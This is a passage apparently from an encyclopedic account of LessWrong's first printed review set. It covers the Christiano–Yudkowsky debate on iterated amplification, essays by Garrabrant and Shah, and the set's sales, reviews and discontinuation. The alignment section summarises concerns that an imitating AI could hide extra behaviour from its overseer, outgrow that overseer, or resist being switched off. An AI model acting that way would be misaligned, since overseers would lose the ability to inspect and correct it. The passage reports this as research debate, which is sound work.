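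Yudkowsky sees an advantage in distillation, because a perfect imitation of a trustworthy person would have only that person's aims. With other programs, it is hard to rule out hidden behaviour. It is easy to check that a program solves a Rubik's Cube, for example, but much harder to check that it does nothing else, such as secretly sending phone signals. But he argues that copying someone perfectly is harder than outdoing them, just as a Go program can beat a master without being able to play exactly like him. An AI able to imitate people perfectly might already be a dangerous superintelligence, and a less exact copy might hide the extra behaviour that the plan was meant to prevent.

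Christiano agrees that perfect imitation isn't realistic and says he never relied on it. He wants a smarter overseer, also built by amplification, to inspect the weaker AI's reasoning, and he wants training methods that look for an AI's worst behaviour. He admits that both are hard problems and says he would be largely convinced the plan was doomed if Yudkowsky could show that either was impossible.

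They also argue about efficiency. Yudkowsky remembered an earlier version in which developers trained a million predictors and used real human behaviour to weed out the dishonest ones. He estimated that this could take 14 million samples, each a person thinking for a day. Christiano thought a cleverer method would need far fewer, but he no longer favoured the idea anyway. He agreed that running a million times slower than rival AI projects would be fatal, and thought that even ten times slower would be "almost totally doomed".

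In his second, shorter piece, "Response to FAQ on Iterated Amplification", Yudkowsky doubts that ordinary training can copy human-like thinking accurately without a long and chaotic struggle. He also doubts that corrigibility has a simple core that would survive as an AI became much more capable.

In the comments online, Christiano complained that Yudkowsky had overlooked a central feature of the plan. Developers would never have to align an extremely powerful AI from scratch, because at each stage they would have help from an AI almost as capable. This is an advantage if the early stages work. But Yudkowsky objects that a system able to learn human-like behaviour would already be dangerous at the first stage, and Christiano's answer doesn't resolve that objection.

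The exchange is unusually good-tempered. Christiano called all the difficulties legitimate, and Yudkowsky recommended giving Christiano as much money as he could use. A reviewer valued the exchange as perhaps the first real conversation they had seen between people who deeply disagreed about Christiano's work.

### Scale and goals

Garrabrant's "Robustness to Scale" names some of the assumptions in arguments like this one. A plan is robust to scaling *up* if it still works when the AI is more capable than expected, which rules out plans that depend on the AI never finding a loophole. A plan is robust to scaling *down* if it also works with a less capable AI. Telling an AI to work out what people really want and then do it, for example, could go badly if the AI gets only halfway. A plan is robust to *relative* scale if it still works when one part of a system outgrows another, such as an AI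 outgrowing its overseer. Garrabrant doesn't insist that every plan should pass all three tests, but thinks people should know when theirs doesn't. The essay mostly introduces vocabulary, and a reviewer praised it for doing so.

The last entry is Shah's "Coherence Arguments Do Not Imply Goal-Directed Behavior", which is about a common argument for expecting advanced AI to be dangerous. Suppose somebody prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples. A trader can keep offering them the fruit they prefer to the one they have, charging a penny for each swap, until they run out of money. A superintelligent AI presumably wouldn't fall for this. According to a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, an agent whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions acts as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function, a score for how good each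 outcome is. People often conclude that the AI will pursue a goal relentlessly and resist anyone who tries to switch it off.

Shah accepts the theorem but not the conclusion, because *any* behaviour maximises some utility function. If an agent chooses its actions by a fixed rule, and the "outcomes" are complete histories of the world, a utility function can assign 1 to every history in which all the agent's actions follow the rule and 0 to every other history. The agent then always gets the top score by following its rule. This works even for a robot that does nothing but twitch, which nobody would describe as pursuing a goal. It also works for the person swapping fruit, if their favourite history is the one in which they trade in circles and pay for it.

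The main reply is that this argument uses a very broad definition of an outcome. In a review, Daniel Filan agreed that Shah's central point was true and proven, but thought the title was a little too strong. In some coherence arguments, the agent won't hand over unlimited money for nothing, and such an agent has something resembling a goal. Others reply that a utility function is informative only when it is simpler than the behaviour it explains. The twitching robot's function just describes its twitching, but a short statement such as "it wants to win at chess" is informative if it predicts thousands of different moves.

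These replies give a better account of what a goal is, but they don't refute Shah's criticism, because they add assumptions that the theorem doesn't contain. Shah never claimed that advanced AI would lack goals. People may well build goal-directed systems because such systems are useful, and that would be a separate reason to worry. In a review a year later, Shah still agreed with the essay and was "somewhat sad" that it still seemed important, having expected the point to be obvious once somebody had made it.

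## Price, sales and reviews, and the end of the printed series

The five-volume set went on sale on 1 December 2020 for $29, including postage. The LessWrong team sold it through the LessWrong website and shipped to North America, Europe, Australia, New Zealand and Israel. It promised North Americans delivery by Christmas if they ordered by 9 December. Ben Pace told buyers elsewhere that there was about a 10% chance the team would have to ask them for more shipping details, and about a 6% chance it would ask them to pay extra or take a refund.

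At first, the order form left out Australia and Denmark and listed Switzerland twice. Early buyers got no receipts because nobody had ticked the box for confirmation emails, so the team offered refunds to anyone who had ordered twice by mistake. Readers in India, Singapore and China asked for copies but couldn't order them. Pace believed that the payment company, Stripe, wouldn't accept money from Russia. One reader there worked out that $29 felt more like $85 at local prices. The team advised most of these readers to wait a couple of weeks and try Amazon, where the set later sold for $30.

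The team also planned to release an ebook on Amazon at the same time as the printed set, and considered selling an EPUB version elsewhere. Neither seems to have come out. A year later a reader still wanted an ebook of the set, and when somebody asked in 2023 why the third set didn't have one, a team member replied that it was extra work and everyone was fairly busy. That team member had partly built a program to turn LessWrong posts into ebooks, but ran into difficulties and never finished it. The team had no plans for an audiobook but was willing to reconsider if enough people asked. The host of a podcast of Scott Alexander's blog offered to help make one.

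### Sales and print runs

The team sold 270 sets on the first day, about one every two or three minutes. Oliver Habryka told readers that the print run was 1,000 and put the chance of running out at around 10%. Sales soon passed 700, and the team doubled the run to 2,000. Sales later reached 1,000.

By 9 December the team had sold 1,600 sets, according to its last call for Christmas orders, *Final Day to Order LW Books by Christmas for US*. A comment on the post soon updated the figure to 2,000. When a reader asked whether a thousand people had bought a copy or two each or one person had bought 1,500, the team answered that over 96% of customers had bought a single set. Only 59 people had voted on the essays, so the sales showed that early sceptics were wrong to doubt that anyone else would want them.

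The size of the first print run is less clear. In a short blog post, *What is the meta-rational thing to do here?*, the economist Tyler Cowen quoted an email in which someone from LessWrong wrote that the team had planned to print only 500 sets and had sold that many in the first 48 hours. The sales figure is consistent with the others, since it falls between 270 and 700, but Habryka was already giving the print run as 1,000 on the first day. The team may have planned 500 and raised the number just before the launch, but nobody explained the difference.

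The team's message of 9 December added that it had increased the print run "by an order of magnitude". Taken literally, that means 5,000 sets if the original run was 500, or 10,000 if it was 1,000, but the team didn't give the number. The set was out of stock on Amazon by September 2021, and a reader who had been waiting for months complained that they couldn't find a copy anywhere. When someone asked that December about printing more, a team member said there were no plans to, "but that was probably a mistake". The team had wanted to make some edits before a second printing and hadn't got round to them. The first set was back on sale by August 2023, when a reader thanked the team for reprinting it.

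The last count for this set alone appears to be 2,000 copies, from December 2020. Three years later, in *The LessWrong 2022 Review*, the team said it had sold "many thousands" of its books from the 2018, 2019 and 2020 reviews together. That could mean sets or single volumes, and 2,000 copies of the first set alone contain 10,000 volumes.

The books were not meant to make money. A commenter asked where the proceeds would go, and the answer, first given on Reddit and then confirmed by the team, was that the team had paid for one print run at a loss. Any profit would go to the nonprofit behind LessWrong, but the team thought a profit unlikely. The first 2,000 sets would have brought in about $58,000, from which the team had to pay for printing and postage, not counting anyone's time.

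### Endorsements

The launch notice by Lagerros included endorsements from four well-known people, who mostly praised LessWrong or its community rather than the books. Tim Urban, who writes the blog Wait But Why, said that LessWrong tends to discuss new ideas five to ten years before everybody else. The economists Bryan Caplan and Scott Sumner praised the rationality community, and Sumner credited it with foreseeing the coronavirus pandemic. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency Ethereum and helped to popularise quadratic voting, came closest to recommending the set. He called essays from LessWrong one of his favourite sources of wisdom and expected people to be reading them decades later.

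Lagerros made larger claims, including that rationalists had "invented cryptocurrency before Satoshi", the pseudonymous creator of Bitcoin. He also called the set a clear place for newcomers to start, a claim reviewers could check.

### Reviews of Epistemology

Pace offered a free copy to anyone with a blog who wanted to review the set, and said he especially wanted to hear from critics of the community. He promised to link to every public review from the sales page, favourable or not.

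One blogger who accepted the offer spent Christmas Day reading Epistemology. The reviewer had written for LessWrong for years, and ended by asking readers to support one of their own posts, which was up for the 2019 collection and was eventually included. They liked the smell of the books, which reminded them of a video game magazine from their childhood, but not the size. The type was very small, and the quotations were even smaller.

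The reviewer's favourite essay was Sarah Constantin's "Naming the Nameless", which argues that style and taste carry a lot of information about a culture and its norms. They also praised Alkjash's essays on having ideas, and had once organised a meetup about them. Yudkowsky's "Local Validity as a Key to Sanity and Civilization" disappointed them most. It compares the steps of a mathematical proof to the laws of a society, since both work only if everyone follows the rules. The reviewer thought this was true but not very new or useful. They found Abram Demski's essay on technical explanation too technical, although they knew more mathematics than most people.

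The reviewer mainly criticized how LessWrong had chosen the essays, arguing that a public vote on a single year's posts was never going to produce a coherent book. The reviewer would have preferred essays on one topic from many years, and wished that Pace had put together a volume that made sense to him instead of taking such care not to influence the result. This is a reasonable complaint about the set as a book, but the community would have learned less about what it valued from a vote that the editors felt free to ignore.

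The reviewer still recommended all the essays and thought LessWrong was in a golden age after several bad years. One commenter disagreed, saying that most of the site was still poor and that it made more sense to follow the few exceptional writers on their own blogs. Another said the review had persuaded them to give LessWrong a second look.

LessWrong's index of posts about its books also lists a "personal commentary" on Epistemology by a user called hamnox, dated 24 December 2020. It is closer to private notes than to a review, and hamnox warned of having put almost no effort into making it relevant to anyone else. The notes mainly apply the essays to hamnox's own projects and habits. After reading Alkjash, for example, hamnox resolved to do much more babbling and less pruning.

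### Gasarch's review

Gasarch, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, reviewed the whole set. In *Review of A Blog Book based on the Less Wrong Blog* (2021), the post in which he shared a draft, he said he had read about LessWrong but had never read the site itself. Among the books' makers, Habryka gave him the opportunity to review the set, and Pace proofread the review and commented on it.

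Gasarch said people should read the set. He graded every essay as excellent, good or "meh", and gave each grade to 15 essays, which he said he hadn't planned.

| Volume | Excellent | Good | Meh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemology | 1 | 6 | 3 |
| Agency | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Coordination | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Curiosity | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Alignment | 2 | 3 | 5 |

Gasarch was one reader, and his opinions differed from the community's. Voters had put several posts about AI near the top, while he thought half of the Alignment volume was "meh". He did call Krakovna's list of specification gaming examples excellent and Yudkowsky's rocket dialogue a great satire. He didn't mention "Embedded Agents", the essay that had won the vote.

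The material in Alignment on Christiano's plan, iterated amplification, bothered Gasarch most. He estimated that it took up about a third of the volume, and all of it seemed to him to be debate about whether the idea was any good. He wrote that he kept yelling at the pages to "JUST TRY IT OUT".

When Gasarch posted his draft on LessWrong, Daniel Kokotajlo, a writer on AI, told him that he had misdescribed the plan and that nobody could properly try it yet because AI wasn't capable enough. Kokotajlo compared the situation to owning a dragon's egg in medieval Europe. The owner can't test ways of training a dragon until the egg hatches, but he can practise on lizards and chickens and think about how dragons might differ.

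Gasarch corrected his description and accepted that the plan was ahead of the technology, but he still objected, now asking how long people should debate an approach that nobody can try. He thought the debate could be worthwhile if it produced interesting results along the way, as research on quantum computers has done for ordinary computing, but he didn't see any here. His criticism is harsh, because both sides of the exchange made their disagreements much more precise, but it is a fair account of how the essays read to somebody from a neighbouring field.

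His other complaints apply to the whole set. Some essays badly needed examples, and some made good points but had no clear point overall. The essays also used a lot of private vocabulary. Gasarch collects new words as a hobby, so he partly enjoyed this, and his review includes a glossary of 30 entries. One entry is "Hansonian death trap", from Zvi Mowshowitz's essay on prediction markets. Gasarch guessed that it referred to Robin Hanson and emailed him to ask what it meant, but Hanson had never heard of it.

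Another entry was "the Sequences", Yudkowsky's early essays on rationality. Gasarch looked them up and found that LessWrong recommends the book version of those essays as the best starting point for newcomers. "Darn," wrote Gasarch, who had started with this set. Pace had said that people could read the set on its own. Gasarch did finish it and enjoyed much of it, but he needed help from a search engine, several LessWrong users and Hanson. Lagerros's "clear place to start" was therefore an overstatement for readers new to the site.

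Gasarch also considered why anyone should pay for essays that are free online. He answered that the good ones are hard to find among so many posts, and that people are more inclined to read a book than a screen. Several buyers had said much the same, including one who found that they read the site to procrastinate but read a book on purpose.

He later reviewed the second set too. By then he had read nine volumes and had "become a Lesswronger", as he put it in *Review of The Engines of Cognition*. The jargon no longer troubled him, though he sometimes came across a paragraph he thought an outsider wouldn't understand.

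### Two more sets

The second set, *The Engines of Cognition*, came out in December 2021 with essays from 2019. It cost $30 and had four books instead of five. Each measured 5 by 7.75 inches, so the pages were about 60% larger than in the first set, and some readers missed the pocket format.

Pace led the project again, but in his *Book Launch* post for the set he gives an outside group, Asimov Collective, most of the credit for putting the books together. Hemlock Printers in Canada printed them. According to LessWrong, the set has over 50 essays, and the designers made the covers and interior art with an image-generating AI system, using the map of the Mississippi from the first set's covers as the starting image. This time the team sold only through Amazon, in the United States and later in Britain, because shipping to other places was too much work.

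The third set, *The Carving of Reality*, followed in August 2023, with 43 essays from 2020 by 29 authors, again in four books for $30. In the *Book Launch* post, Raymond Arnold described foreign shipping in the first year as "extremely effort-prohibitive" and said the team would sell only in the United States. A reader then found that Amazon was offering the set in Germany and Britain, apparently by buying copies from the team and reselling them. Arnold hadn't checked because he was tired of book administration by then. He also admitted that the LessWrong logo was out of line on the spine of the book about coordination.

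Early on, Habryka considered making later books either very cheap, at $5 to $10, or luxurious hardbacks. In the end, the price hardly changed.

### Why the books stopped

In December 2023 the team announced that it wouldn't print books for either the 2021 or the 2022 review. Each earlier set had taken four or five months of staff time, and the team had lost money on the sets once it counted that time. It also had less funding than before and more to do, as it was now running a conference venue and a grants programme as well as the forum.

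A reader asked how much somebody would have to donate for another set to be made. One team member estimated at least $20,000 and perhaps $40,000, based on a couple of months of salary and some scattered work during the year. A colleague's first thought was ten times as much, because only two people were working full-time on the organisation's top priority. Losing one of them for a month or two could cut its progress by as much as 30% and make everybody else's time less valuable too. The first team member agreed that $200,000 was closer to the real cost, but suspected that it was the price at which the team would be delighted to do the work. They thought a $40,000 donation might still change some minds, partly because it would show how much someone wanted the books.

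The lower figure is roughly what the team would spend on wages, and the higher one also includes the value of other work it would have to neglect. The higher figure is much harder to check, but it probably better explains why a small team stopped printing the books.

A team member had said that the books sold "at cost", and a reader objected that if this meant the cost of printing each copy, the team was selling at a loss. The team member explained that they had set the price so that a whole print run would roughly break even, counting some labour but less than people's full salaries. This fits the announcement, since a set could cover its printing bill and still lose money once the team counted full salaries.

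Another reader said they would happily have paid $40 or $50 for each set. Charging $20 more per set would have recovered $40,000 over 2,000 sets, assuming the higher price put nobody off and ignoring Amazon's share. To recover $200,000 that way, the team would have had to sell 10,000 sets.

Some readers couldn't see why the work took so long when the essays already existed. A team member said they had once thought the same, but each of the three sets had taken hundreds of hours, and sometimes more than a thousand. The year before, the team had tried hiring someone to make the books, but that hadn't worked out, and the search itself had been expensive. The team now wanted someone with good taste who could manage the whole project alone and redraw diagrams for print, but didn't have such a person.

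The team hoped to replace the books with a good ebook, and perhaps an audiobook. The announcement mentioned that a machine might read the essays aloud. One reader begged the team not to do this, arguing that it would make the writing look less valued than having no audiobook. A team member promised a human narrator if the team made an audiobook.

The yearly reviews continued, with the results published on the site. On the "Best of LessWrong" page, people can read the winning posts from each printed set as a sequence, an ordered series that tracks their progress. These appear to be the original posts, without the editors' changes for print. The team planned similar sequences for the years without books, and it displays the top fifty or so posts from each review prominently on the site. The index of posts about LessWrong's books has entries as late as August 2026, but lists no book launch after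 *The Carving of Reality*.
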